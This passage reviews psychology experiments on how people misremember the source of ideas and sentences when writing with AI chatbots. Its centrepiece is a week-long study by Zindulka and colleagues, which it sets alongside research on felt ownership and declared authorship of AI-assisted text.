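On this account, the error comes from a quick judgement based on the general character of the memory. Careful reasoning could in principle correct it, but Perfect and Stark suspect that people either don't reason this way or have nothing useful to reason from.

These experiments varied what people did with an idea, and the psychologists inferred the mental work involved. Preston and Wegner found better evidence that people treat effort as a sign of authorship by producing the effort artificially. They had 26 students solve anagrams such as OLCKC on a computer, apparently taking turns with a partner in the next room. Each anagram stayed on the screen for four seconds before the solution appeared. At certain moments a red dot appeared, and the student had to squeeze a handgrip. In a surprise memory test afterwards, the students said which anagrams had come up on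 their own turns and whether they had solved them.

Students claimed 10.5% of their partner's solutions as their own if they squeezed while the anagram was on the screen and let go when the solution appeared. With any other pattern of squeezing, including none, they claimed between 2.8% and 6.2%. Squeezing and then letting go feels much like solving a problem, with strain and then relief when the answer comes. Distraction is a poor explanation, because students who squeezed throughout claimed the fewest solutions. Preston and Wegner got the same result by printing anagrams in a font that was hard to read. The errors became less common when people paid attention to where the effort was coming from.

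Squeezing a handgrip does not help solve an anagram, so the feeling of effort can evidently mislead people about where an answer came from even when they did no useful thinking. This may matter for someone who struggles with a problem for ten minutes and then asks a chatbot, since the answer arrives just as the strain ends. In the experiment by Qin and colleagues, thinking alone before turning to AI kept people's ideas more independent. Although none of these studies tested it, thinking alone first could also make people more likely to mistake the chatbot's answer for their own, unless they write down their own ideas before asking.

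### Giving ideas away

The standard experiment makes these errors look like people taking credit because it never asks anyone to recall somebody else's ideas. Hollins and colleagues added that task. In one experiment, 40 people worked in pairs, each naming eight examples of categories such as fruit and furniture. Half later tried to recall only their own examples, and the other half only their partner's.

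After one day, 5.7% of the examples people listed as their own had come from their partner, and 16.3% of those they listed as their partner's were their own. After a week, the figures were 13.4% and 30.6%. People credited their own ideas to their partner at least roughly twice as often as they claimed their partner's ideas.

Participants also "remembered" examples that neither person had named, and mostly credited their partner with them. After a week, these false memories made up 22.6% of the examples they listed as their partner's and 10.3% of those they listed as their own. Psychologists call this the "it had to be you" effect. People expect to remember their own ideas well, so when a memory is too vague to place, they conclude that the idea was somebody else's.

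Whether people seem biased against themselves depends on how their errors are counted. People remember their own ideas better than their partner's, so they have more of their own to misplace. Suppose someone remembers 60 of her own ideas and 30 of her partner's, and puts 20% of each in the wrong list. Her own list will have 48 correct ideas and 6 of her partner's, an error rate of 11%. Her partner's list will have 24 correct ideas and 12 of her own, an error rate of 33%. The higher error rate in her partner's list makes her seem more inclined to give away credit than to take it, even though she misplaced the same share of each person's ideas.

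When Hollins and colleagues counted errors by who had first had the idea, the difference disappeared. In one experiment, people sorted everything they remembered into two columns, and after a week they misplaced 17.2% of their own ideas and 22.1% of their partner's. They were slightly more likely to take credit than to give it away, but the gap could be due to chance. The 22.1% figure is the relevant one for the analyst's memo, and it suggests that people could often claim a partner's ideas even with no general bias towards themselves.

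The same imbalance in memory might explain a well-known finding from social psychology. In 1979 Ross and Sicoly asked couples how much of the housework each partner did, and asked students and supervisors how much each had contributed to a thesis. The two shares often added up to more than 100%. People who remember more of what they did themselves would give such answers even if they weren't vain. If memory is the cause, a writer could overestimate her overall share of a memo and still be unbiased about who supplied any particular idea.

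To find out what goes wrong over a week, Hollins and colleagues also asked 81 people to write down everything that came to mind, putting the ideas they were looking for in one column and anything else in another. Ideas from the wrong person came to mind no more often after a week than after a day, but people more often accepted them as the ones they wanted. Delay therefore harmed people's judgement about the source, not their search. The results are also hard to explain with the strength account, because people were more willing to accept examples that nobody had named than examples from the wrong person, although the new ones should have been the weakest memories.

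Improving an idea changes which of the two errors is more common. Perfect and colleagues asked people to recall either their own ideas or their partner's. Among ideas that nobody had improved, people credited their own ideas to their partner more often than they claimed their partner's as their own. Among ideas they had improved, the reverse was true. Improving increased only the errors in people's own favour, and Perfect and colleagues concluded that it creates a mistaken belief about ownership instead of making the two sources harder to tell apart in general.

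### What this predicts for co-writing

To pick the port from the chatbot's list, the analyst had to read it and perhaps picture a strike. In the experiments, neither hearing an idea again nor imagining it made people more likely to claim it. When she added the line about the company's stock, she worked out something new about somebody else's idea, which is much closer to what the students did with the brick.

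Rewording falls in between. Writing a sentence takes mental work, and the analyst may later mistake that for the work of having the idea. But the students in these experiments wrote down improvements, not paraphrases, so rewording alone is less certain to have the same effect. The post-hoc personalization that Bhat and colleagues observed includes both kinds of change. Replacing "however" with "but" takes hardly any thought, while supporting the model's claim with an example from one's own life improves it. The example should make the writer more likely to claim the idea, and the 2012 results suggest this would be because of the thinking it took, not because it is personal.

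The older experiments are a worse guide to how many AI ideas people will claim. Participants in the studies by Hollins and colleagues contributed as many ideas as their partners, whereas a chatbot can produce a dozen risks while the analyst thinks of two. When Marsh, Landau and Hicks gave recognition tests to groups of different sizes, people who had supplied a smaller share of the ideas also claimed fewer of the others'. They may have reasoned that an idea they could not place had probably come from someone else. A writer who knows that the chatbot supplied most of the ideas could make the same guess. But she may also develop far more of its suggestions than the students did of each other's, and she has no memory of a voice to help her recognize which ideas were not hers.

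People should remember AI ideas as their own more often when they have rewritten and developed them than when they have accepted them unchanged, though the size of this difference is less clear than its direction. Zindulka and colleagues tested this prediction with a chatbot. If the prediction is right, a conscientious writer who reworks every suggestion is more likely to forget where her ideas came from than one who pastes them in unchanged.

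## What people remember a week after writing with AI

Older experiments suggest that the analyst is likely to claim the chatbot's point about the port as her own because she wrote it out and developed it. Zindulka and colleagues tested whether this happens with a chatbot in a preregistered experiment, which they presented in April 2026 at CHI, a leading human-computer interaction conference. Their results are the most direct evidence so far on source confusion in co-writing.

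The researchers recruited 200 people online and analysed data from the 184 who completed both sessions properly, most of whom used AI tools at least several times a week. Each participant worked on eight practical problems, such as how to reduce plastic pollution in the oceans or how to help employees spot scam emails, and entered five ideas of one to three keywords for each. On alternate problems, a panel beside the text fields contained a chatbot running on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, and participants could copy its suggestions across. On the other problems, the researchers locked the chatbot and disabled pasting.

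After entering all 40 ideas, people went through them again in the same order and wrote a sentence about each, this time with the chatbot available for every other sentence. Each person therefore made about ten solutions entirely alone, about ten with the chatbot at both stages, and about ten in each of the two mixed workflows.

About six days later, people saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 that they had never worked on. Each sentence appeared with its problem but without the original keywords. People first said whether they remembered working on the solution. If they did, they said whether they had come up with the idea on their own or "with AI support", answered the same question about the sentence, and rated how sure they were of each answer. Hardly anyone expected a memory test, with only 18 people guessing at the start of the second session that it would be about remembering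 their earlier work.

Most people had good item memory. They recognised about 98% of the solutions they had made alone and 88% of those they had made with AI at both stages. In the mixed workflows, they recognised 97% when they had written the sentence themselves and 95% when they had used AI for it. They were worse at rejecting solutions they had never seen. They wrongly recognised 18% of the unseen solutions to problems that were new to them and 39% of the unseen solutions to problems they had worked on, even though every solution in the second group contained a distinctive name. One of these solutions was to use "AquaClean bio-magnetic kelp" to collect microplastics.

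### Who had the idea, and who wrote the sentence?

The table shows how often people correctly identified the source of solutions they recognised. The figures are estimates for a typical participant, and "AI" means the person had the chatbot available at that stage.

| Idea | Sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Own | 37.7% | 79.0% |
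| Own | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

The analyst's sentence about the port belongs in the second row, because the idea came from the chatbot and she wrote the sentence. People in her position correctly attributed such ideas to the chatbot only 37.7% of the time, which is worse than guessing at random. They mistook the other 62.3% for their own, or about six of the ten such ideas each person had.

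When people had used AI for both the idea and the sentence, they later claimed only 20.7% of the ideas as their own. Writing the sentence alone tripled the share of AI ideas they claimed, as older experiments on improving other people's ideas would predict. The ideas themselves can't explain this difference. Someone who had used the chatbot to find five ideas about ocean plastic, for example, alternated between writing a sentence alone and writing one with AI, so both sets of ideas came from the same few minutes with the chatbot on the same problem.

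The size of the error is harder to compare with those experiments. Perfect and Stark's students claimed only about 11% of the ideas they had improved, but they had to recall ideas unaided, so they could claim only ideas that came to mind. Zindulka and colleagues showed people every sentence and gave them two answers to choose from, so guessing alone would have produced many false claims.

Some answers scored as errors may also have been right. The researchers classed an idea as AI-supported if the person had the chatbot available when entering it. Someone who ignored the chatbot and thought of beach clean-ups alone would have been right to claim the idea a week later, but the researchers would have marked the answer wrong. The 62.3% figure could therefore overestimate how often people claim ideas that came from an AI. This scoring rule doesn't explain why people claimed three times as many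 ideas when they had written the sentence themselves, because they should have ignored the chatbot equally often in both cases.

The question about the "underlying idea" was also ambiguous. Suppose someone entered only the keyword "workshops", and the chatbot turned it into a sentence about interactive training on the warning signs of scam emails. The person could fairly say the idea behind the whole solution had AI support. The same ambiguity arises if a person turns the chatbot's "workshops" into a detailed plan. The analyst's case is clearer, because the claim that both warehouses use one port came entirely from the chatbot.

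People also credited the AI with 36.0% of the ideas they had come up with alone but written out with its help. In a University of Bayreuth press release, Zindulka says that people who make this mistake may underestimate their own abilities. If the analyst had asked the chatbot to write the sentence about the exchange rate, she might later have thought the idea was the chatbot's.

People were much better at remembering who wrote the sentences than who had the ideas. Even in the mixed workflows, they correctly remembered who wrote 79–80% of the sentences.

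### Why "95% lower odds" does not mean 95% lower accuracy

Zindulka and colleagues report that the odds of correctly naming an idea's source were 95% lower when the idea came from AI and the person wrote the sentence. Odds are the ratio of correct to incorrect answers, so this figure does not mean that people were almost always wrong.

People correctly remembered the source 92.4% of the time for solutions they made entirely alone, and 37.7% of the time when they had put an AI's idea into their own sentences. Accuracy was therefore 55 percentage points lower, a 59% drop. The odds of being right were 95% lower, falling from about 12.2 (92.4 / 7.6) to about 0.61 (37.7 / 62.3). If accuracy itself had been 95% lower, people would have been right less than 5% of the time.

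The two measures differ even more for the sentences. Using AI for the idea lowered the odds of being right about the sentence by 65%, but accuracy fell only from 91.5% to 79.0%, a relative drop of 14%. When accuracy is close to 100%, even a small rise in errors changes the odds a lot, because there were few errors to begin with. The accuracy figures are more useful for estimating how many false claims of authorship to expect in a document.

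### Separating memory from guessing

A person who has forgotten who had an idea still has to answer, and with two options will often guess correctly. Zindulka and colleagues therefore also analysed the answers with a multinomial processing tree, a statistical model that treats each answer as the result of a chain of steps. The model uses how often people give each answer to estimate how likely each step is.

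Imagine 1,000 ideas that people had with AI support, which they meet again a week later:

1. People recognise 86% of the solutions, or 860. They skip the source questions for the other 140.
2. They remember the source of 39% of those they recognise, or 335, and correctly credit the AI.
3. They have forgotten the source of the other 525 and guess. They guess "AI" 43% of the time, which gives 226 lucky correct answers, and claim the remaining 299 as their own.

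People correctly credit the AI with 561 of the AI ideas they recognise, but 226 of those answers (40%) are guesses. They forget the source of a recognised idea 61% of the time, and then guess "own" 57% of the time and "AI" 43% of the time. They therefore claim about 35% of the recognised AI ideas as their own (0.61 × 0.57) and credit the AI with about 26% of their own recognised ideas (0.61 × 0.43).

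The researchers fitted a separate tree to the answers about sentences.

| | Ideas | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the solution | 86% | 86% |
| Remember the source, if they recognise it | 39% | 62% |
| Guess "AI" after forgetting the source | 43% | 60% |
| Claim an AI contribution they recognise | 35% | 15% |
| Credit the AI with their own contribution | 26% | 23% |

When people forgot where an idea came from, they more often guessed that it was theirs, but when they forgot who wrote a sentence, they more often guessed that it was the AI. Zindulka and colleagues suggest that an idea easily seems to be one's own because it resembles a thought, with few sights or sounds attached, while people associate fluent sentences with chatbots. They also think people remembered the source of sentences better than the source of ideas because the test showed the sentences word for word but left out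 the ideas.

The 35% is an average over very different cases. In the earlier table, people claimed as their own 62% of the AI ideas they had written out themselves and 21% of those they had written out with AI. A writer who mostly rewrites the chatbot's suggestions should expect a rate closer to 62%. The tree can't represent this difference because it gives everyone a single probability of remembering and a single probability of guessing "AI" for all their ideas. Zindulka and colleagues found that it reproduced the average answers well but not how the answers varied together, and they advise against applying its percentages to individual solutions.

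The tree may also underestimate how strongly people lean towards claiming ideas. Simple averages of the figures in the earlier table suggest that people claimed about 42% of the AI's ideas as their own and credited the AI with about 22% of theirs. For sentences, both figures are about 15%, so there is no lean.

The unseen solutions could explain part of this discrepancy, because the tree uses the same guessing tendency for those that people falsely remembered. If people credited most of these to the AI, as in the "it had to be you" effect with human partners, the estimated tendency to guess "AI" would rise for both ideas and sentences. Both methods show that people claimed more ideas than they gave away but did not do so with wording. A bias towards crediting the AI with sentences is less certain.

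### Did people work out the idea's source from the sentence?

People saw the sentence during the test but not the keywords. Someone who had forgotten where the idea came from could have decided who wrote the sentence and assumed that the idea had the same source. That assumption would be wrong only in the mixed workflows, where the idea and the sentence had different sources, so it would produce much the same pattern of errors that Zindulka and colleagues found.

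This explanation is easier to test if the results include how often people credited the AI with the idea, correctly or not.

| | Own sentence | AI sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Own idea | 7.6% | 36.0% |
| AI idea | 37.7% | 79.3% |

People's answers depended about equally on who had the idea and who wrote the sentence. The odds of answering "AI" were about seven times higher when the idea came from the AI, and also about seven times higher when the AI wrote the sentence. If people had relied only on the sentence, the two rows would be the same, and if they had relied only on their memory of the idea, the two columns would be the same.

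These two effects explain nearly the whole pattern. People credited the AI with 7.6% of the ideas in solutions they made alone. Multiplying the corresponding odds by the effect of an AI idea and then by the effect of an AI sentence gives a prediction of about 81% for solutions where people used the AI for both, and the actual figure was 79.3%.

Zindulka and colleagues conclude that using AI consistently, for both the idea and the sentence or for neither, supports memory. But people may have remembered the source of the idea no better in consistent workflows than in mixed ones. They may have scored better only because the idea and the sentence had the same source, so guessing from the sentence gave the right answer. If so, letting an AI do both steps gives a writer a reliable clue about where the idea came from but doesn't improve their memory of it.

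Who wrote a sentence influenced people's judgments about whose idea it was more than the reverse. When people judged who wrote a sentence, the source of the idea changed the share who answered "AI" by only 9 to 13 percentage points, while the real source of the sentence changed it by about 70 points. This makes sense if people used the sentence, which they could see, to work out where the idea came from.

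Participants could have known who wrote the sentence by remembering it or by recognising the style. When asked about their strategies, 58.2% mentioned writing style, including tone, grammar, length, and British or American English, and 11.4% mentioned content, such as a technical term or an idea they doubted they could have come up with.

Participants were right about 80–90% of the sentences, while people who try to spot AI text in strangers' writing do little better than chance. Participants are therefore unlikely to have relied on style alone. Zindulka and colleagues go further and argue from this comparison that style can't have been the main clue, but it could have contributed a good deal, because participants knew how they write themselves. Someone who always writes "colour", for example, has good reason to doubt having written "color".

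When people had written all the sentences themselves, they credited the AI with 37.7% of its ideas but only 7.6% of their own. Style can't explain this difference either, so they must have remembered something about the ideas or noticed something in their content.

People may also mistake the work of developing an idea for the work of having it, which is the explanation from the older experiments. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could show people only the keywords, or rewrite every sentence in the same style before the test. If people still claimed more of the AI's ideas as their own when they had written them out themselves, the style of the sentences could not be the reason.

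The distinction matters most when the analyst doesn't have the memo in front of her. If a colleague asks about the port over lunch, she has no sentence to judge by and might well remember that the idea came from the chatbot. When she rereads the memo before signing it, she sees the port described in her own words, and both explanations predict that she will think the idea was hers.

### Confidence that does not help

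When the idea came from AI and participants had written the sentence themselves, their accuracy about the idea's source was 55 percentage points lower than when they had worked alone, but their average confidence was only about 5 points lower (80.0 versus 85.2 on a scale from 0 to 100). This makes the error more serious, because an analyst can't count on feeling unsure about the sentences whose origin needs checking.

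In the mixed workflows, people were also about as confident when they misattributed an idea as when they attributed it correctly. The difference was 1.7 points when AI had written the sentences for their ideas and 0.8 points when they had written the sentences for AI ideas, both small enough to be due to chance. When people had worked entirely alone, they were 10.6 points more confident about ideas they attributed correctly than about ideas they misattributed, and when they had used AI at both stages, the difference was 5.0 points.

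A second analysis found that when the AI supplied the idea and people wrote the sentences themselves, greater confidence went with slightly more errors (r = −.09). The correlation is tiny but has a plausible explanation. People may claim an idea because they recognise their own wording or remember working on it, and a clearer memory would then make them surer of the wrong answer.

Confidence was a better guide to who wrote a sentence than to who came up with an idea. In all four workflows, people were 5.5 to 11 points more confident about sentences when they were right than when they were wrong. The analyst could put some trust in her confidence about who wrote the sentence, but very little in her confidence about who thought of the port.

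At the end of the test, people estimated what percentage of their answers had been right. Their estimates were too high by about 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences in relative terms, so someone who got 60% of the ideas right would typically have guessed about 67%. People who thought they had done well on ideas had done hardly any better than the rest (ρ = .13, which could be chance). People also got credit for rejecting solutions they had never seen, so the scores measure more than source memory.

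This is modest overconfidence on average, but people were about as confident in the workflow where they were usually wrong as in the other workflows that involved AI. If the analyst looked up only the points whose origin she was unsure of, she would probably not look up the port.

### Other partners, other tools, longer projects

Zindulka and colleagues compared working with AI to working alone. No group worked with another person, so the experiment can't show that people confuse their own work with a chatbot's more often than with a colleague's. The older experiments with human partners used tasks too different for a direct comparison. Zindulka and colleagues do point out one practical difference, which is that a human partner may remember her own contribution, or have notes of it, and can object when somebody else claims it.

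People might confuse sources more or less often with other tools. The chatbot had its own panel, so people could associate its suggestions with a distinct place. Inline suggestions have no separate place, so their source should be harder to remember, though the experiment did not test this. GPT-4.1-mini was also a small model with no information about how each participant wrote. A model that imitated the user's style would remove the clue that more than half of the participants mentioned.

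The task differed from office work in ways that could affect the results in either direction. Participants produced 40 short solutions in about 75 minutes, on problems they had no particular stake in, and the solutions may have blurred together. The analyst had one memo and a handful of risks, which should be easier to keep apart. But she rereads her memo, which makes the port more familiar, while participants didn't see their sentences again until the test. She could also check the chat history if she thought to, but participants couldn't.

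The researchers tested memory after only one interval, so nobody knows whether most of the confusion arises within an hour or builds up over the week. In the older experiments, people made more errors after longer delays. An analyst who signs the memo the same afternoon would therefore probably make fewer errors than these participants, and one who returns to it after three months would make more.

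The experiment did not test longer projects, in which a person and an AI revise the same text many times. *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing* (2026), a commentary by a medical author who typically revises a manuscript about 20 times, describes how the author and an AI model take turns revising a text until it may be hard to tell how much of the wording is still the author's own. The commentary offers this as personal experience and says there is no empirical evidence on it. In the experiment, each sentence was written in a single round, with or without AI, and people remembered fairly well who wrote the sentences. They may not remember as well after 20 rounds of joint revision.

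As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication. The main comparison is fairly reliable because each person contributed many solutions to every workflow and the differences are large. The exact percentages are less reliable because they come from one sample, one chatbot and one set of problems.

### People who only read AI text

The analyst knew at the time that she was using a chatbot, but her colleagues on the purchasing committee may read text from an AI model without thinking about where it came from. *Who—or What—Told You?* (Metzger, Bühler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether readers keep track of a text's source without being told to.

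In one study, 101 German speakers were asked to imagine preparing for a pub quiz by looking up facts online. Participants read descriptions of six websites, three with AI-written content, such as ChatGPT, and three with human-written content, such as Wikipedia. They then saw 84 trivia statements, each in a simplified screenshot of one of the sites. After a short unrelated task, they took a surprise test with the same statements and 42 new ones. For each statement, they either said it was new or named the website where they had seen it.

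Metzger and colleagues were interested in the wrong answers because people who remember the type of source should tend to make mistakes within that type. Someone who remembers that an AI wrote a statement, but forgets that it was ChatGPT, will guess another AI site such as Gemini rather than Wikipedia. The researchers used a processing tree to separate this kind of memory from lucky guesses.

When people recognised a statement but had forgotten which website it came from, the estimated chance that they remembered whether an AI or a human wrote it was 0.00 for AI-written statements (standard error 0.06) and 0.12 for human-written ones (standard error 0.05). These estimates are too imprecise to show that readers remember human sources better. Readers could usually tell old statements from new ones, but the estimates suggest that they rarely remembered whether an AI or a human had written a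 statement.

Memory for the particular websites was almost as poor. Metzger and colleagues acknowledge that people may not have paid attention to the sources, rather than forgotten them. They plan a follow-up in which the sources are more noticeable.

An experiment with an explicit label suggests that people may not pay attention to a text's source. König, Podszun and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, gave 774 German adults a text about nutrition from ChatGPT, fewer than 200 words long. For about half of them, a one-sentence note directly below the text said that ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence, had written it. Later in the same survey, only 41.5% of these people identified the AI as the source. The other 58.5% said that the text had named no source, so they had either missed the note or forgotten it.

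Co-writers seem to remember sources better than readers do, though the tasks differ too much to say how much better. In the experiment by Zindulka and colleagues, people remembered the source of 39% of the ideas they recognised, even after a week, probably because they had used the chatbot themselves. The committee members who only read the analyst's memo may be a poor safeguard even if she labels the sentence about the port as the chatbot's, because they may not take in the label.

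### Facts that feel like one's own knowledge

The point about the port is both an idea about risk and a factual claim about where two warehouses ship from, so the analyst might make a slightly different mistake and believe she already knew the fact. Adrian Ward, a marketing researcher at the University of Texas, found in 2021 that people who look up facts online can make this mistake.

In the experiment closest to a test of source memory, participants answered 50 general knowledge questions, some using Google and others using Wikipedia. They then saw the same questions mixed with 20 new ones and said whether they had answered each from their own knowledge, answered it using the internet, or not seen it before. Texas McCombs' *We're Not as Smart as Google Makes Us Think We Are* reports that Google users were far less accurate than Wikipedia users and more often credited themselves with answers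 they had found online. Both tools gave the same answers, but a Wikipedia page also contains other material that can later remind people where they found the answer.

The mistake also affected how well people expected to perform. In an experiment in Sanchez (2022), *People attribute information they found online to their own memory instead of the internet*, people took one quiz with or without Google, then predicted their score on another quiz without it. Those who had used Google expected to do better than the others, but did not. An analyst who thinks she knows a supplier well because she has just read a chatbot's answers about it might likewise see less need to look anything up, though the experiment did not test how people check documents.

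Two of Ward's experiments suggest why this happens. When he delayed the search results by 25 seconds, people who used Google were no more confident in their own knowledge than people who had answered alone. People were also less confident when they wrote down an answer before searching than when they just searched. Google is so fast, Ward says in Texas McCombs, that people have no chance to think about what they do and don't know. The delay or the written answer let them see that they hadn't known.

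Preston and Wegner's handgrip experiment raises the worry that struggling with a problem before asking a chatbot could make its answer feel like one's own. In Ward's experiments, a pause or an attempt of one's own had the opposite effect, at least on confidence. Ward did not test source memory in those two experiments, so it remains unclear whether people who only think about the problem first are more likely to mistake the chatbot's answer for their own. People who also write down their thoughts can compare them with the finished text.

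## Feeling of ownership and declared authorship

In the experiment by Zindulka and colleagues, people who had worked with a chatbot a week earlier identified most of the AI ideas they had written out themselves as their own. Yet when researchers ask people about a text they have just written with AI, they usually say it feels less like theirs than a text they wrote alone. This is a problem for the claim that writers check AI content less strictly because they take it for their own. If the memo never felt like the analyst's own work, she may have no reason to check it less strictly.

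### The AI ghostwriter effect

Draxler and colleagues compared whether people feel they own AI text with how they sign it. In July 2022, they had 30 people each post four postcards from New York on a blog-style website. Each person wrote one card alone, changed up to 30 words of a card written by GPT-3, picked one of three AI cards, and received one AI card they could not change. For each card, they answered "To whom should this text belong?" on a scale from "me" to "AI".

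People mostly said that the AI cards should belong to the AI. But when the website gave them a blank field for the author, only six or seven of the 30 people mentioned the AI for each kind of AI card. Most entered their own name. Draxler and colleagues call this difference between felt ownership and declared authorship the AI ghostwriter effect.

Forgetting can't explain the effect, because people signed the cards in the same session they received them. Some didn't mention the AI because they saw it as merely a tool, and some because they expected readers to take offence. One thought this was fine as long as the person reviewed the text before sending it. The purchasing committee makes a similar assumption about the analyst's signature.

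People may also not have realized that they could name an AI as an author. In December 2022, Draxler and colleagues gave 96 other people a finished postcard and a list of possible authors that included "AI" and "GPT-3". Of these, 71 (74%) named the AI, compared with seven of the 30 people who had received a finished card in the first study. The list probably explains much of the rise, though a quarter still left the AI out.

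Each of the 96 participants also received a card that they were told a human ghostwriter called Sasha had written, although GPT-3 wrote that one too. They felt slightly more ownership of the AI's card than of Sasha's (d = 0.21), and 79 of them credited Sasha, while 71 credited the AI.

Draxler and colleagues report the difference in credit as highly significant (χ² = 31.92), but this figure appears to be a mistake. Their test compares the number of people who credited only the human with the number who credited only the AI. Because the totals for human and AI credit differ by eight people, the test can't give a value above 8. The formula gives the published value when the 71 people who named the AI are compared with the 17 who did not name the human. People may well credit human ghostwriters more readily than AI, but a gap of eight people is weak evidence for it.

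People who felt less ownership of the AI's card were only slightly more likely to name the AI (a rank correlation of .24). The name on a memo is therefore weak evidence of whether the signer feels the text is their own.

Later work suggests that people give AI more credit when they can choose how much. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, gave students seven options for assigning authorship, from the student alone to the AI alone. Of the 29 students who had programmed with ChatGPT, only two claimed sole authorship. Sixteen would have acknowledged ChatGPT or listed it as a secondary author, and 11 would have made it a co-author or the main author. But these students were answering a researcher's question, which is easier than admitting to AI use in public.

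### What makes a text feel like one's own

AI help makes people feel less ownership of a text even when they write most of it themselves. In *Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026), 176 people wrote a business email alone, a project proposal with AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", an AI model presented as a writing coach. The writers had to request each suggestion, which was at most one sentence long, and about 30% of the finished text came from the AI. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their ownership 1.03 points lower for the proposal than for the email, and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter than for the email. The three tasks were different kinds of writing, so the AI may not have caused the whole drop.

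Half of the participants, chosen at random, had given the researchers a sample of their writing, and the AI imitated their style. They felt 0.43 points more ownership than the others, although they used about five percentage points more AI text. Imitating a writer's style may harm source memory, since many people in the experiment by Zindulka and colleagues used style as a clue to who had written a sentence. Nobody seems to have tested whether personalised suggestions are harder to trace to the AI.

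Zhang and colleagues recommend five design patterns for preserving authorship: suggestions only on request, short suggestions, imitation of the writer's style, an AI that acts as a coach, and visible marking of AI text while the writer decides whether to accept it. Only the advice about style has direct support from their experiment. Both AI tasks used short, marked suggestions on request, so the experiment had no comparison for those three features, and only the cover letter task had a coach. The marking also disappeared when a writer accepted a suggestion and the grey text turned black, so a writer who returned to the document a week later would have seen no difference between her own sentences and the AI's.

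The average loss of ownership can hide large differences between people. Bergh and Vassar gave 55 computer science students three short programming tasks in C. Some could use ChatGPT, and the rest could use Google with its AI features switched off. Students with ChatGPT called 45% of the code their own, compared with 81% in the Google group. On an ownership scale from 1 to 5, the ChatGPT group averaged 2.92 and the Google group 4.30.

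But the students used ChatGPT in different ways. Fifteen of the 29 pasted in the instructions or starter code and accepted its solution, while the other 14 wrote code themselves and used ChatGPT only to check or debug it. Their answers about how much of the code was theirs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points, so few students may have felt that about 45% of it was theirs. Bergh and Vassar do not compare the ownership ratings of the two groups.

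People feel more ownership of AI-written text when they contribute more to the prompt. In 2025, Nikhita Joshi and Daniel Vogel of the University of Waterloo had people write prompts of 3 to 150 words, which an AI model turned into short stories. The longer the prompt, the more the story felt like the person's own.

This could be because a longer prompt contains more of the person's ideas or because it takes more work. A follow-up study, *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (Joshi and Vogel, 2026), helps separate these explanations. To submit a prompt of fewer than 150 words, people had to hold down a button for up to a minute or move a slider up and down as many as 225 times. The closer the prompt was to 150 words, the less they had to do. Twenty-nine people tried both methods after using an ordinary button. The table shows the medians.

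| How people submitted the prompt | Words in the prompt | Felt ownership (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary button | 15 | 28 |
| Holding a button | 35 | 41 |
| Moving a slider | 49 | 47.5 |

Ownership was more closely related to how mentally demanding people found the task (r = .50) than to how many words they wrote (r = .28). One person said moving the slider created "a slightly deeper connection since I sort of had to work for it". Moving a slider adds nothing to a story, so even useless effort seems to make something feel more like one's own. Useless effort similarly led people to falsely claim authorship in Preston and Wegner's handgrip experiment. But everyone used the ordinary button first, so practice may explain some of the increase in ownership.

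In a second experiment, 30 other people also saw AI-generated questions about how to expand their prompts, such as how the characters' relationship influences the story. Those using the button or slider typically wrote about 150 words, but they did not feel significantly more ownership than people in the first experiment. Samples this small could have missed a moderate gain, but the result fits the idea that ownership depends more on a person's own thinking than on how many words they type.

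The analyst developed the point about the port herself, so it may have felt more like her own than a paragraph she had pasted in.

### Why people might later claim what did not feel like theirs

The findings conflict less than they first appear to. Students who had used ChatGPT felt less ownership of their code but still called nearly half of it their own. Researchers also usually ask people to rate their ownership of a whole text on a scale, while Zindulka and colleagues asked about one idea at a time and allowed only two answers. A writer could feel that a memo is only half hers and still claim several of the AI's ideas when she has to choose between herself and the AI.

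One explanation for the remaining conflict is that people feel ownership of ideas they have developed, but not of wording they have pasted in. This fits the memory results, in which people claimed the AI's ideas three times as often when they had written the sentences themselves. It also fits the design of most ownership studies, which gave people finished AI wording, such as whole postcards or sentences to accept. In an experiment by Lehmann and colleagues, cited by Joshi and Vogel, people felt more ownership of AI suggestions when they worked them into the text by hand than when the software inserted them.

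But people also feel less ownership when the AI helps with the ideas, according to research summarised in *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025), a study of creative writing with AI. Zindulka and colleagues cite a similar result from a brainstorming experiment. These findings compare work done with AI to work done without it. To test the explanation, researchers would have to compare AI ideas that people developed with AI ideas they pasted in, and ask about ownership of the idea and the wording separately. Draxler and colleagues came closest when they compared the postcards that people edited with those they could not change, and they found no clear difference in ownership. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because the study had only 30 people and they could change at most 30 words.

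Another possibility is that felt ownership grows as people forget the source. On the first Monday, the analyst knows that the port came from the chatbot, which may keep the point from feeling fully hers. Once she has forgotten, it could feel like her own idea.

The only experiment we found that measured ownership twice showed no such growth. Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized but Unowned*, asked 470 people to write about their past year. Half then wrote three personal goals for the coming year, and the other half had to retype, word for word, three goals that GPT-5.2 had based on their writing. Two weeks later, 332 of them rated their ownership of the goals again. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

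| Who wrote the goals | Ownership at the start | Ownership after two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| The person | 6.22 | 5.84 |
| The AI | 4.19 | 4.23 |

The gap in felt ownership between people's own goals and the AI's goals narrowed from about 2.0 to 1.6 points because people felt less ownership of the goals they had written. Their ownership of the AI's goals hardly changed. People who came back and people who dropped out had given similar ratings at the start, so dropouts probably do not explain the result.

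This is evidence against the idea that AI text comes to feel like one's own just because time passes. It is weaker evidence about what happens when people forget the source, because Chi and colleagues did not ask participants who had written the goals. Participants had only three goals to remember and saw them again, in the AI's exact words, before rating their ownership, so many probably still knew that an AI had written them. The analyst, by contrast, will reread the point about the port in her own words. People may also be slower to adopt a goal for their own lives than a point about a supplier's warehouses.

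Ownership ratings and memory answers may also measure different things. The question "Did you come up with this idea?" is about an event, so the answer is right or wrong. But a person who remembers who wrote a text could still answer "To whom should this text belong?" either way, because that question is about what would be fair.

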